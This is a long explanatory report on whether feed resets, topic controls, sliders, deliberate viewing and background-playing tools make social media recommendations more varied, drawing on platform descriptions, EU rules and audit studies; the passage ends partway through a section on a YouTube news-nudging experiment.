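TikTok introduced its refresh in March 2023. Grover and Wang, two of the company's product heads, wrote that people who used it would see videos "as if they just signed up for TikTok". It doesn't affect the accounts they follow or their existing settings, such as keyword filters. In a March 2026 report under the EU's code on disinformation, TikTok explains that a refreshed feed begins with a number of new videos, including popular ones, and that the user's responses to them shape what comes next. Users can't undo a refresh, according to Tom's Guide's *Bored of your TikTok For You page?*

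Instagram began testing its reset in November 2024. According to Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset*, the reset clears recommended content from the main feed, Reels and the Explore page, and recommendations become personalised again over time. Users can also review the accounts they follow and unfollow some. Morris (2024) reported in *Instagram feed filled with junk?* that the reset doesn't delete a person's data or change how the company serves advertisements. Snapchat has a similar function, but Webwise's *Reset your algorithm*, an Irish guide for parents, says it resets most, but not all, of the signals used for personalisation.

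On YouTube, the nearest equivalent to a reset is deleting the watch history. YouTube's *View, delete or turn watch history on or off* states that future recommendations will not be based on deleted history. But likes still affect recommendations, and earlier "Not interested" feedback and activity elsewhere in the person's Google account may too. YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* gives separate instructions for clearing each of these.

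Turning off YouTube's watch history stops new viewing from influencing recommendations but leaves the old history in place, so somebody who does this to escape a narrow feed may keep the profile that made it narrow. People who both delete their history and turn it off get no recommendations on the homepage. YouTube can also delete history automatically once it reaches a chosen age, which would let old interests drop out gradually.

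| Function | What it clears | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok refresh | Recommendations based on past behaviour | Followed accounts, keyword filters and other settings |
| Instagram reset | Suggestions in the main feed, Reels and Explore | Stored data, advertising and followed accounts, unless the user unfollows them |
| Snapchat reset | Most signals used for public content | Some effects of follows, blocks, dislikes and demographic details |
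| Deleting YouTube history | Past viewing, plus searches from the same period | Likes, "Not interested" feedback and other Google activity |
| Turning off YouTube history | Nothing, but new viewing has no influence | Existing history |

After a reset, a platform may stop using Ana's old viewing to rank her feed without deleting the records, so it could start using them again. If she follows fifty cooking accounts on Instagram, their posts can also still fill much of her main feed, because she chose those accounts herself. Unfollowing some of them would reduce that repetition.

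A new account has no follows, likes or history, so Ana would also lose everything she wanted to keep. It may not be a completely clean start either. Before creating their test accounts, Kaplan and colleagues reset each device's advertising identifier and wiped the TikTok app's data, in case the company had stored information that linked one account to the next. They didn't test whether TikTok links accounts this way, but someone who opens a second account on the same phone probably won't take these precautions.

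TikTok counted 3.17 million clicks on its feed refresh in the EU in the second half of 2025. One person who refreshed five times adds five to that total, and the count doesn't show whether they liked the result or found that it never lasted. TikTok also reported 61.2 million for "Not interested", but it labels that figure as users in one place and as clicks in another.

### Deleting a YouTube history

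The nearest thing to a test of a reset is one part of the 2022 YouTube audit by Liu and colleagues. Some of their automated accounts watched videos on one topic and then deleted them from their history one at a time. The average fall of 77% in the topic's share of the homepage hides a large difference between topics:

| Topic | Before any viewing (all accounts) | After 40 videos | After deleting the history |
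|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-right | 2% | 20% | 0% |
| Political left | 6% | 30% | 0% |
| Political right | 9% | 24% | 4% |
| Antitheism | 11% | 32% | 24% |

For the first three topics, deleting the history brought the share back to around its starting level or below, as a working reset should. For antitheism, it fell only from 16 videos in 50 to 12, which was not statistically significant. Most of the antitheist videos that remained came from channels the accounts had watched and then deleted from their history. With so few recommendations, this could be chance, or YouTube may have kept some information about the accounts' interests.

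None of the topics became less common in the control accounts, so time alone does not explain the fall in the other three topics.

These accounts had not liked videos or subscribed to channels, and they deleted everything within hours of watching it. A person with ten years of likes and subscriptions would leave much more data behind. The researchers also stopped measuring once the accounts had finished deleting, so the test shows that deletion can clear a topic from the homepage but not how long the change lasts.

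Researchers who audit YouTube often rely on deleting activity to get a clean account. Liu and colleagues cleared each account's entire YouTube activity after every run. *It is just a flu* (2020), an audit of pseudoscientific videos, erased recent activity before each repetition so that earlier searches and viewing would not affect the next results. This shows that specialists trust deletion, but it isn't evidence that nothing carries over.

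For TikTok's and Instagram's resets, we have only the companies' descriptions, and platforms' descriptions of their own controls are not always reliable. *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, a report featured by the Social Science Research Council, covers 86 child-safety features on four platforms and classes 51 of them as failures. Those 51 include features that were buried in the settings, so fewer than 51 didn't work at all.

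### When the viewing stays the same

After a reset, the system starts learning a user's preferences again in the same way as before. If a refreshed account behaves like the new TikTok accounts in the audits, and its owner watches the same things as before, most of the old feed should return within about 200 videos.

The earlier example of Ana's feed, in which cooking grew from half to 86% in ten updates, shows when a reset would help. Suppose she resets it to an even split. If her tastes are the same, cooking will be back at 86% after another ten updates. But suppose her tastes have reversed, and she now engages with 60% of travel videos and 50% of cooking videos:

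| Updates | Cooking, same tastes, after a reset | Cooking, new tastes, no reset | Cooking, new tastes, after a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 86% | 50% |
| 5 | 71% | 71% | 29% |
| 10 | 86% | 50% | 14% |
| 20 | 97% | 14% | 3% |

If Ana's tastes have changed, resetting saves her ten updates because the system doesn't have to unlearn her old preference first. The reset doesn't stop the feed from narrowing again, this time around travel. At the tenth update, the feed she never reset is more varied, but only because it still contains so much cooking.

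A reset should therefore help most when a feed reflects interests the user no longer has. It should also help more when the history is long, because a long history made the YouTube homepage slower to adjust to new viewing, and a reset would remove that history at once.

Real users would probably rebuild their old feeds more slowly than the test accounts did, because they respond less consistently. Claims that a feed recovers in a fixed number of days can't be right for everybody, because the speed depends on how much people watch and how clearly they respond.

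A reset feed may also settle on a different topic. The TikTok accounts that responded equally to gaming and food did not all end up seeing the same topic most often, so a person with several equal interests could perhaps reset a feed full of one and get a feed full of another. That would relieve boredom for a while, but the feed would be no more varied.

A refreshed feed opens with popular videos, which may not match the user's old interests, so resetting could briefly widen the feed. But if many people start from much the same ones, their feeds will also be more alike until the system learns their tastes.

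### Do old interests return by themselves?

A more pessimistic view is that TikTok's refresh wears off no matter what the user does. Salvatore Romano of AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, told the Mozilla Foundation in 2023 that the refresh deletes no data from TikTok's servers. He described it as a break from familiar topics, after which the system returns to "the old stuff you used to like". He recommended opening a new account for a true fresh start.

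Romano's organisation has studied TikTok's recommender, so his opinion carries some weight, but he cited no test of the refresh. TikTok says that new interactions inform later recommendations, which leaves open whether it ever uses old interactions again to rank videos.

Users can't easily tell whether a reset has worked. If cooking returns to Ana's feed a month after a refresh, TikTok may have gone back to her old data. But she may also have watched a few cooking videos without thinking about it, or still follow several cooks. TikTok also lists location, language, time zone and type of device among the factors it uses, and a refresh changes none of these. If cooking is popular with people who share her country and language, she may see a lot of it even if TikTok no longer uses her history.

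Kaplan and colleagues' cloning method could distinguish between these explanations. They list the refresh among the controls whose effectiveness is "not fully understood", but they tested only skipping and "Not interested". Researchers could make two copies of an account that had watched cooking videos, refresh one, and run both alongside a new account. If all three then skipped every video and cooking rose again only in the refreshed copy's feed, Romano would probably be right. If all three instead watched cooking videos, and these took over the refreshed copy's feed faster than the new account's, the old data would still be having an effect. Researchers would need many copies of each account, because identical accounts can get very different feeds, and they would have to measure the variety of the whole feed.

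### TikTok's own measures against repetition

Whether a refreshed feed narrows again also depends on what the platform does to prevent it. In the post that announced the refresh, Grover and Wang write that TikTok generally avoids showing two videos in a row by the same creator or with the same sound, and tries not to repeat videos a person has already seen. It also limits some themes that are allowed on the platform but could be harmful if seen too often, such as sadness, extreme dieting and sexually suggestive content. When its systems find several such videos in a set they are about to recommend, they replace some with videos on other topics. The company said it had made more than 15 updates to these systems in a year.

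The rule about consecutive videos does little for the variety of subjects, since ten sourdough videos by ten different bakers, each with its own music, would pass. Replacing whole themes would do more, but that measure covers sensitive topics, not harmless ones like baking. TikTok also says that it works to intersperse a variety of topics. In the audit by Baumann and colleagues, more than a year after this announcement, gaming still dominated some accounts' feeds, which suggests that TikTok does not tightly limit harmless interests.

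### What European rules say about resets

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommenders, "as well as any options" for users to modify or influence them (quoted in Reviglio and Fabbri, 2024). This requirement doesn't oblige platforms to offer a reset. A platform that provides several ways of ordering content must let users choose between them directly.

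Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires the most popular platforms to let users depersonalise their feeds. Webwise tells parents that the Act requires these platforms to let users reset or depersonalise their feeds, but offering a reset isn't compulsory. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that neither Article 27 nor Article 38 creates a general right to a full reset.

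The European Commission (2025) goes further in its guidelines on protecting minors, recommending that platforms let minors reset their recommended feeds "completely and permanently". It also recommends that feedback, such as a request to see less of something, have a "swift, direct and lasting impact" on recommendations, and that platforms prioritize explicit signals over watch time and clicks. After a certain amount of interaction with the recommender, platforms should also encourage minors to search for new content. This encouragement could help with the problem that a reset leaves unsolved, because it prompts minors to change what they watch.

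The guidelines cover all platforms open to minors except micro and small enterprises. They are voluntary, but according to National Law Review's *European Commission Issues Guidelines on the Protection of Minors* (2025), the Commission will use them as a benchmark for judging whether platforms meet their legal duty to protect minors.

A "permanent" reset presumably means that the platform must not go back to using behaviour from before the reset to rank the feed, not that the feed can never become personalised again. If so, a refresh that worked as Romano describes would not qualify, and Snapchat's might not either, because it keeps some signals.

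But a reset that cleared everything could conflict with the recommendation about lasting feedback. If a fifteen-year-old had spent months rejecting videos about extreme dieting, a reset that erased those rejections could bring the videos back. Snapchat keeps blocks and dislikes after a reset, and YouTube keeps "Not interested" feedback when a user deletes their watch history. These resets are less complete but may protect such a user better.

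### Removing one interest instead of all of them

Trattner, who researches news recommenders, argues that many people need something more precise than a reset. He gives the example of somebody who spends two weeks reading and watching everything about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness. A full reset would clear the interest in the illness along with every interest the person wanted to keep, and the system could later infer the unwanted one again.

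He proposes three requirements. If a user pauses or removes a topic, that choice should last for the stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. Users should be able to suspend a single inferred interest without losing the others. And platforms should explain how they will choose recommendations afterwards, for example whether popular content or followed accounts will replace what was removed. The effect of a milder "show less" request could still change with later behaviour, as long as the user knows that it will.

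In the TikTok audit, some rejected topics returned once accounts began watching them again. Under Trattner's first requirement, by contrast, reading one article on a paused topic would not end the pause. That would suit Ben, who wants betting videos kept out of his feed even if he gives in and watches one. It would suit Ana less well if she excluded cooking, regained her interest a year later and had forgotten the setting. A fixed end date or a visible list of exclusions would reduce that risk.

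The system would also have to decide what belongs to a topic. Someone who excludes disaster videos may still want flood warnings from a local newspaper. Trattner accepts that classification will be imperfect and wants platforms to show how they have interpreted a request so that users can correct it. He would also exempt search and followed accounts, so an exclusion would apply only to videos the person hadn't asked for.

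These requirements are easy to test. Trattner suggests checking whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline, and whether people understand the feed that replaces the old one. He adds that these tests would not show that resets reduce polarisation or improve mental health, and that better controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

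Removing individual interests works only when people can name the ones they no longer want to see. If Ana still likes all five subjects in her feed but is tired of seeing nothing else, excluding one would leave her with four.

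## Do topic settings, sliders and written requests make a feed more varied?

Several platforms now let users ask for something new by naming topics, moving sliders or typing a request. In experiments, such controls have changed what people see, but they haven't reliably made it more varied.

### Sliders for political news

Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a news recommender in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* They ran the experiment in late 2021 and first published it in 2024. They recruited American voters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept 102 who knew enough about politics and passed the attention checks. Half could only vote articles up or down. The other half could also move two sliders for each of 11 topics, such as abortion, guns and taxes. One slider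 set the average political stance of the recommended articles on that topic, and the other set the topic's share of the recommendations.

The system chose from 35,000 articles, each with a stance rating from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative). Participants first answered a questionnaire about their views on each topic and their interest in it, which gave everyone a starting profile. The system then scored each article:

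score = 0.4 × learned preference + 0.6 × (topic match + stance match) / 2

Learned preference is the probability that the person would vote for the article, predicted from the article's words. The system updated this prediction after every vote. The two matches measure how well the article fits the person's profile, and a perfect fit scores 1. Moving a slider changed the profile, but people without sliders kept the profile from the questionnaire, so only their votes could change the ranking.

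Suppose Ana has voted for many articles about guns but now moves her sliders towards trade. An article about guns might have a learned preference of 0.9 but matches of only 0.2 and 0.3, so it scores 0.51. An article about trade with a learned preference of 0.4 and matches of 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.67, so it ranks higher. In this system, a request could outweigh a person's past behaviour.

Each participant voted on 30 articles, which took about an hour. The slider page opened automatically after every five articles and after three downvotes in a row. People therefore saw these controls much more often than they would see a setting in a menu.

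Liu and colleagues compared the 200 top-ranked articles at the start and end of the session. They measured extremeness as the average distance from a neutral stance, which can range from 0 to 2, and variety as normalised entropy over the five stances. They also divided participants into thirds according to where they started on each measure:

| Starting level | Change in extremeness: sliders | Change in extremeness: no sliders | Change in entropy: sliders | Change in entropy: no sliders |
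|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| Lowest third | +0.15 | −0.12 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Middle third | −0.43 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.27 |
| Highest third | −0.40 | −0.01 | −0.37 | −0.24 |

People with sliders tended to move away from extreme articles if they started with many of them, and slightly towards them if they started with few. The researchers suggest that users may be looking for a "sweet spot" in between. Variety fell by almost the same amount in both groups. The sliders seem to have preserved variety in the middle third, but people with sliders lost more of it in the highest third.

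The overall difference in extremeness between the groups was not statistically significant. The differences within each third were significant, but each third had only 34 people, or about 17 per group. The researchers made 16 comparisons between the groups over four measures. Six met the usual threshold for significance, more than chance alone would normally produce, but none met the stricter threshold that corrects for making so many comparisons. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which count a difference in only one direction, and only three of the six results would remain significant with two-tailed tests. The experiment therefore tentatively suggests that people used the sliders to adjust how extreme their news was, but it gives no sign that the sliders kept it more varied overall.

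### More moderate but less varied

A feed can become more moderate and less varied at the same time because the two measures respond to different things. Here are three lists of ten articles with the same average stance:

| Ten articles | Average stance | Extremeness | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of each stance, from −2 to +2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| All neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five at −2 and five at +2 | 0 | 2 | 0.43 |

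If Ana's recommendations changed from the first list to the second, she would lose every liberal and conservative article along with the extreme ones. Her stance slider would stay in the middle because it shows only the average. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a more detailed control that would let someone ask for only liberal articles on abortion but both liberal and conservative ones on taxes. They warn that it might overwhelm users.

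Variety may have fallen in both groups because both versions learned from the votes, which could have started a feedback loop. However, the entropy figures cover only political stance, so they would not show any variety someone gained by using the topic sliders to read about more subjects.

The experiment also tested whether people noticed how narrow their news was. At the end, both groups agreed that they had seen diverse political perspectives. The researchers then showed the group without sliders a chart of the stances of the articles they had read, and when asked again, that group agreed substantially less. People with sliders felt they had learned more about how news recommenders work but reported enjoying the system less. A visible profile may therefore help people recognise a narrow feed even when its controls don't widen the feed.

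### A slider for variety itself

People used the news sliders to choose the topics and stances they wanted. In *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) let people ask for variety directly. They first interviewed 17 active users of the film website MovieLens. Of the 16 who answered, 12 had at some point felt that the recommendations were too similar to what they had already seen. But most of those who gave an opinion on this were neutral, and said that narrow or broad suggestions could each be useful depending on the situation.

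The researchers then ran a six-week experiment with 1,859 active users at the end of 2022. About a third saw no change to the site. Another third got an extra row of broad recommendations on the home page. The rest got the row plus a slider with five levels of diversity.

To build the slider, Sun and colleagues used descriptive tags to sort every film on the site into 24 clusters. At level 1, the system recommended films from five similar clusters. Each higher level added about five more clusters, and at level 5 each page of 24 films contained one from every cluster. Within those limits, the system still chose films it predicted the user would like. The slider returned to level 3 each time a user logged back in.

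People rarely used the slider. Over the six weeks, those whose past ratings covered a wide range of films used it an average of 0.93 times each, and those with narrower histories 0.67 times, though both groups logged in around ten times a month. The overall average of about 0.8 means at least a fifth of people never used the slider, and the true proportion was probably much higher, since some people must have used it repeatedly.

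In a survey afterwards, 75 people who had the slider gave an average preferred level of 3.2. This could mean they liked a moderate amount of variety. But 3 was the default, so some may have preferred what they were used to. An average near the middle could also result from some people wanting very narrow recommendations and others wanting very broad ones.

MovieLens doesn't show films, so the experiment could not record what people watched. It did record which films they rated. The researchers scored the variety of these ratings by the average difference between pairs of films, so a higher score means more variety:

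| Past ratings | Slider | No change to the site |
|---|---|---|
| More varied | 0.364 | 0.346 |
| Less varied | 0.344 | 0.365 |

The differences are small and in opposite directions, and the researchers report no significant effect on this measure. In the three months after the slider disappeared, people with narrower histories who had used that version of the site opened 2.4 film pages per session, compared with 1.7 for those who had seen no change. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the slider encouraged people to leave their comfort zones. But someone can open more pages and still look only at thrillers, and the films this group went on to rate were no more varied.

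The researchers had told the people whose site didn't change that they might see different content. In the survey, those with more varied histories rated their recommendations as broader than before, at 3.47 on a scale from 1 (narrower) to 5 (broader), almost the same as the 3.54 from similar people with the slider. The announcement alone may therefore have made some people feel that their recommendations had widened. Among people with narrower histories, the difference was larger (3.07 without any change and 3.53 with the slider).

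The row of broad recommendations on its own did about as well as the slider, and slightly better in a statistical model of satisfaction. The researchers conclude that people would rather receive a varied list than adjust a control to get one. The evidence is weak, because average satisfaction scores differed by about 0.1 points or less, but it fits the low use of the slider. It also suggests that a platform that wanted to widen people's feeds would have to add some of the variety itself.

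### When people can't name what they want

Topic controls work only for people who have a topic in mind. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) studied "vague intent", their term for when people are bored with their feeds but don't know what they would like instead. Both researchers list addresses at the Chinese app Xiaohongshu.

The researchers first interviewed 12 people who used Xiaohongshu or Douyin for at least half an hour a day. All 12 had noticed repetition, and nine said they had wanted something different without being able to say what. One said, "I can't search for a hobby I haven't heard of." Eight usually kept scrolling and hoped for something better, six switched to another app and four tried searching. Three pressed "Not interested", and one of them said that more posts from the same category replaced the ones they rejected.

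Xie and Qi built a system called Red-Rec for such people. After somebody has scrolled past about 20 posts, a button appears. If they tap it, a language model generates a description of their feed, for example that 75% of it is about food and fashion and that they tend to pause on travel posts. It then offers three or four options to click, such as more travel, less food or a complete surprise. After at most one follow-up question, the system replaces 20–30% of the posts with new material each time the feed refreshes.

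The 12 interviewees also tried a prototype on a deliberately narrow feed. Several were surprised by how one-sided the description made it look, and all of them clicked an option instead of typing. Nine preferred a system that comments after a few minutes of browsing. They mostly saw little use in one that waits for a request, and some thought comments after every refresh would be intrusive.

The researchers then tested Red-Rec with 28 other people in a laboratory. After a short warm-up, each participant used three versions of a feed for 15 minutes each. Everyone used a plain feed and a feed with a search box. For the third version, half got Red-Rec, and half got a chat window that used the same language model but only displayed "How can I help you?" until the participant typed something. Each feed started with about 80% of its posts in two of 14 categories.

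| | Plain feed | Search | Chat that waits | Red-Rec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories viewed | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| Increase in normalised entropy | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Seconds before viewing a category that was rare in the starting feed | 412 | 198 | 247 | 89 |

(The researchers report entropy in bits. Dividing by the maximum for 14 categories gives the figures here.)

Red-Rec users viewed nearly twice as many categories as people with the ordinary chat window. Only half of the chat group opened the window in the first five minutes. Of the seven who didn't, four said they didn't know what to say and three hadn't noticed the icon. Red-Rec users found their tool took less effort to use than the chat group did, and they felt just as much in control.

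This is the best result for variety among the three experiments, but it comes from a single session with 320 fixed posts. Participants may have welcomed new subjects partly because the researchers had chosen the narrow ones. Someone with no interest in skincare will be glad to see other subjects in a feed full of it, whereas a real narrow feed usually reflects what the person has enjoyed. The instructions also mentioned repetition, which may have encouraged people to look for a change.

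The number of categories viewed partly reflects what Red-Rec put into the feed rather than what people chose. People did seem interested in the new posts, spending an average of 4.8 seconds on each, compared with 2.3 seconds on the original ones. Unlike the chat window, Red-Rec started the conversation, described the feed and offered options, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered most. Everybody tried the plain feed and the search box before the chat tools, so practice or tiredness could have affected how the chat tools compared with them.

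### What the platforms offer

Instagram's topic control is called Your Algorithm. It began as a test on Reels in October 2025, according to Social Media Today, a trade publication. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes the launch that December and later updates, which brought the control to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. Users see a summary of the topics Instagram has inferred they like, and can add topics, remove them or type in what they want to see more or less of. A change made in Reels, Explore or the main feed applies to all three. Some recommended posts carry a label naming the topic that led to the recommendation, such as "From Running".

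Instagram explains how it produces the topic list in an essay that appears on Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory. Its recommender represents each post as a set of coordinates, with similar posts close together. People couldn't read those coordinates, but language models can now name clusters of posts, for example "men's fashion". Users can tell the system what they want with the same names.

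Facebook has a similar control, also called Your Algorithm. In October 2026 it added a chatbot that lets people add or remove interests in ordinary language (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*).

On Threads, Meta's text-based app, people can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. The effect lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Because the post is public, it is a poor way to ask for content about an illness or another private interest. Threads also has custom feeds, which show posts about chosen topics or from chosen people, according to *User Control*, Meta's list of its settings.

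TikTok's Manage Topics setting has sliders for broad subjects such as travel and sports. These suit someone who wants less sport in general, but they are less useful to someone who is tired only of sourdough videos. Typed requests can be more precise if the system interprets them correctly.

The companies reveal little about how they combine users' requests with their behaviour. The clearest statement is about Facebook, where the system gives an interest extra weight for a limited period after somebody adds it, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*. Instagram's announcement says recommendations will adapt to requests, but it doesn't include a formula like the one in the news experiment.

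Platforms get far more data from ordinary behaviour than from explicit requests. When Meta (2022) introduced "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons on Facebook, it explained that likes and other interactions generate billions of examples, while the new buttons provided far fewer. A single request could have little effect compared with the thousands of videos a person has watched or skipped, unless the platform gives requests extra weight.

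Informal trials suggest that requests have some effect. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added snowboarding to a list of interests and was surprised by how quickly Reels seemed to adjust, although Instagram labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. We can't tell from one person's impression how large the change was, how long it lasted or which subjects it displaced. Impressions can also be wrong, as on MovieLens, where people thought their recommendations had broadened when nothing had changed.

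Instagram's announcement gives no figures on how many people use Your Algorithm. A writer for Social Media Today predicted that "few people are actually going to enact" manual controls in general. That is an opinion, but the rarely used slider on MovieLens and the unopened chat windows in the Red-Rec study support it. Participants in those studies were active users of a film site and paid volunteers, so ordinary users might make even less effort.

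### Does asking for a topic widen the feed?

Giving users more control doesn't necessarily make their feeds more varied. If someone asks for only football and gets it, the control has worked as intended, but the feed has narrowed. The effect on variety depends on which topic a person names, how common it already is in their feed and how much of it the platform then shows.

Suppose Ana's feed is split evenly between cooking, football, music, news and travel, and she asks for science, which she never sees. If science takes up a share p of the feed and the other five subjects divide the rest equally, then on the ten-category scale:

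normalised entropy = [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln 5] / ln 10

| Science's share of the feed | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 |
| 17% | 0.78 |
| 42% | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.36 |

Her feed is most varied when science makes up about 17% of it, the same share as each of the other subjects. At 42% the feed is no more varied than before she asked, and above that it is less varied. If she asks for more cooking instead, any increase makes the feed less varied, because cooking already has an equal share. Raising it from 20% to 40% lowers the entropy from 0.70 to 0.65. Ben sees only football, so almost any new subject makes his feed more varied. Giving one a fifth of his feed raises the entropy from 0 to 0.22.

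The design of a control can affect which of these requests people make. Instagram and Facebook start with a list of topics based on what each person has already done in the app, and Instagram also invites people to highlight three topics for 2026. Picking three favourites from the list will probably narrow a person's feed, while noticing what is missing and typing it in could widen it. The chart in the news experiment and the descriptions in Red-Rec both made people more aware of how one-sided their content was, so seeing the list could encourage some people to add something new.

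A request can also correct a mistake that the recommender would not detect by itself, such as the apparent underestimate of people's interest in celebrity videos in the sleep-reminder experiment. If Ana asks for science, her request prompts the system to test an interest it would otherwise have ignored. Facebook's temporary boost would work well if she likes what she gets, because her viewing would then keep science in the feed after the boost ends.

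But if the first few videos are lectures when she was hoping for pictures of galaxies, she may skip them, and science could disappear again once the extra weight runs out. On Threads, she would have to repeat her request every three days unless her behaviour had already changed the feed. A longer-lasting setting would give the system more time to find science videos she likes, but it would also keep showing her science if she had only been curious for an evening.

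Most of these controls still expect users to name a subject, which nine of the 12 people in the Red-Rec interviews found difficult. Instagram's Adam Mosseri has said Your Algorithm will eventually accept "moods, vibes, or content types" as well, according to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers*. That could help people who know how they want their feed to feel but can't name a topic. It would make the feed more varied only if the system responded with unfamiliar subjects. A request for something relaxing could also bring up more of the bread videos a user already watches.

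## Can people widen a feed by watching differently or using outside tools?

Watching different videos can change a feed, and so can software that plays them in the background. In the strongest test, a browser tool that played news roughly doubled the share of news that YouTube recommended, and the increase lasted at least a week after the tool stopped. Most of this research took place on YouTube in desktop browsers. It mainly measured politics, news or misinformation, so there is less evidence on whether these methods make a feed cover more subjects.

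### What deliberate viewing changes

A recommender usually can't detect why somebody watched a video, so people can prompt it to recommend a subject by deliberately watching videos about it. The effect depends partly on how much past viewing the system counts. Suppose Ana has watched 400 cooking videos and then watches 40 about astronomy, and each topic's share of her feed equals its share of the videos the system counts. If the system counts her whole history, astronomy makes up about 9% of the feed. If it counts only her last 100 videos, astronomy makes up 40%. Real systems are more complicated, but this may be why YouTube's homepage adjusted more slowly when Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots with long viewing histories.

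Ana also has to find the new videos. If astronomy makes up 2% of her feed, she would have to scroll through about 2,000 videos to find 40 about astronomy. A search would find them in minutes. Even then, her feed may change without becoming more varied, as happened on Bilibili when an automated viewer reversed its habits.

### Forty debunking videos

Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, tested whether accounts could watch their way out of conspiracy theories. In March 2021 they ran ten automated accounts for each of five topics. Each account watched 40 videos that promoted a conspiracy theory and then 40 that debunked it, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers scored the top ten recommendations beside the videos, counting +1 for each one that promoted misinformation, −1 for each that debunked it and 0 for the rest,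 and took the average:

| Topic | Start | After 40 promoting videos | After 40 debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |

Watching videos that promoted false claims made the recommendations significantly worse only for 9/11 and vaccines. Watching debunking videos afterward significantly improved the recommendations for every topic except the moon landing.

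The videos that replaced the misinformation varied by topic. For 9/11, the share of recommended videos promoting the conspiracy theory fell from 43% to 13%, and neutral or unrelated videos took most of their place. For vaccines, promoting videos disappeared, but debunking videos rose from 9% to 37% of recommendations. That is a good result for somebody who wants accurate information about vaccines, but somebody bored with the subject would have been worse off, because the combined share of videos arguing for or against the conspiracy theory rose from 22% to 37%.

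The accounts' histories may also explain less of the improvement than they seem to. The researchers recorded the final recommendations beside debunking videos, which probably influenced what was recommended. When Liu and colleagues opened the same video each time, watching 40 neutral news videos made no significant difference to the recommendations beside it.

On the homepage, which Tomlein's team did not classify, watching neutral news reduced left-wing content from 32% to 18%. On average, this worked less well than pressing "Not interested", which takes seconds, while watching 40 videos can take many hours. Neither team measured the effect of watching fewer than 40 videos, so we don't know whether fewer would have been enough.

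### Watching the other political side

Software can choose the corrective videos instead. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) trained automated accounts on 100 left-wing or 100 right-wing videos. A program called CenterTube then played up to 100 more to try to bring the average political slant of the homepage to zero. It had learned by trial and error whether to play a left-wing, centrist or right-wing video next, and it mostly chose videos from the side the account had not been watching.

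| Accounts | Homepage | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | Before | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| Left-leaning | After 25 extra videos | 43% | 36% | 21% |
| Left-leaning | After 100 extra videos | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| Right-leaning | Before | 24% | 32% | 45% |
| Right-leaning | After 25 extra videos | 26% | 28% | 46% |
| Right-leaning | After 100 extra videos | 29% | 28% | 42% |

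For left-leaning accounts, the first 25 videos produced about 60% of the total drop in left-wing recommendations. Normalised entropy across the three groups rose from 0.92 to 0.99. Right-leaning accounts changed much less, with entropy rising from 0.97 to 0.98. Their additional left-wing videos displaced more centrist videos than right-wing ones.

A hundred extra videos doubled these accounts' histories, but would add little to the history of someone who has watched thousands. An average of zero is also a poor measure of variety, for the same reason as the average stance set by the news sliders. The researchers inferred each video's slant from the politicians and other partisan figures followed by Twitter users who had shared it. In their main audit, they could do this for only about a third of the videos the accounts encountered.

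### Playing news in the background

Some of the same researchers later tried a similar approach with real people. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) first used 8,600 automated accounts to find a workable number of news videos to add. The accounts replayed the viewing histories of 215 Americans, then watched news from 39 outlets that the news-rating company Ad Fontes Media considered reliable and balanced. Adding more news videos generally had a larger effect. When the added videos equalled 10% of an account's history, the share of news in its recommendations rose to 1.86 times the earlier level, and at 50% it rose to 3.64 times.

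The team then built a browser extension and recruited 2,142 Americans who used YouTube more than once a week. The experiment ran between November 2022 and January 2023. For the first week, the extension only recorded what people saw and watched. For the next two weeks, it played a recent news video every ten minutes for one group, in a part of the browser they couldn't see. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning outlet, two from centrist outlets and one from a right-leaning outlet. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, with a link to YouTube's news section, and a control group saw no change. The extension kept recording for a fourth week.

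The analysis covers the 1,188 people who watched enough YouTube during the study. In the group with background videos, the share of news changed as follows:

| | Week before | Two weeks with background news | Week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| News among recommendations | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| News among videos watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

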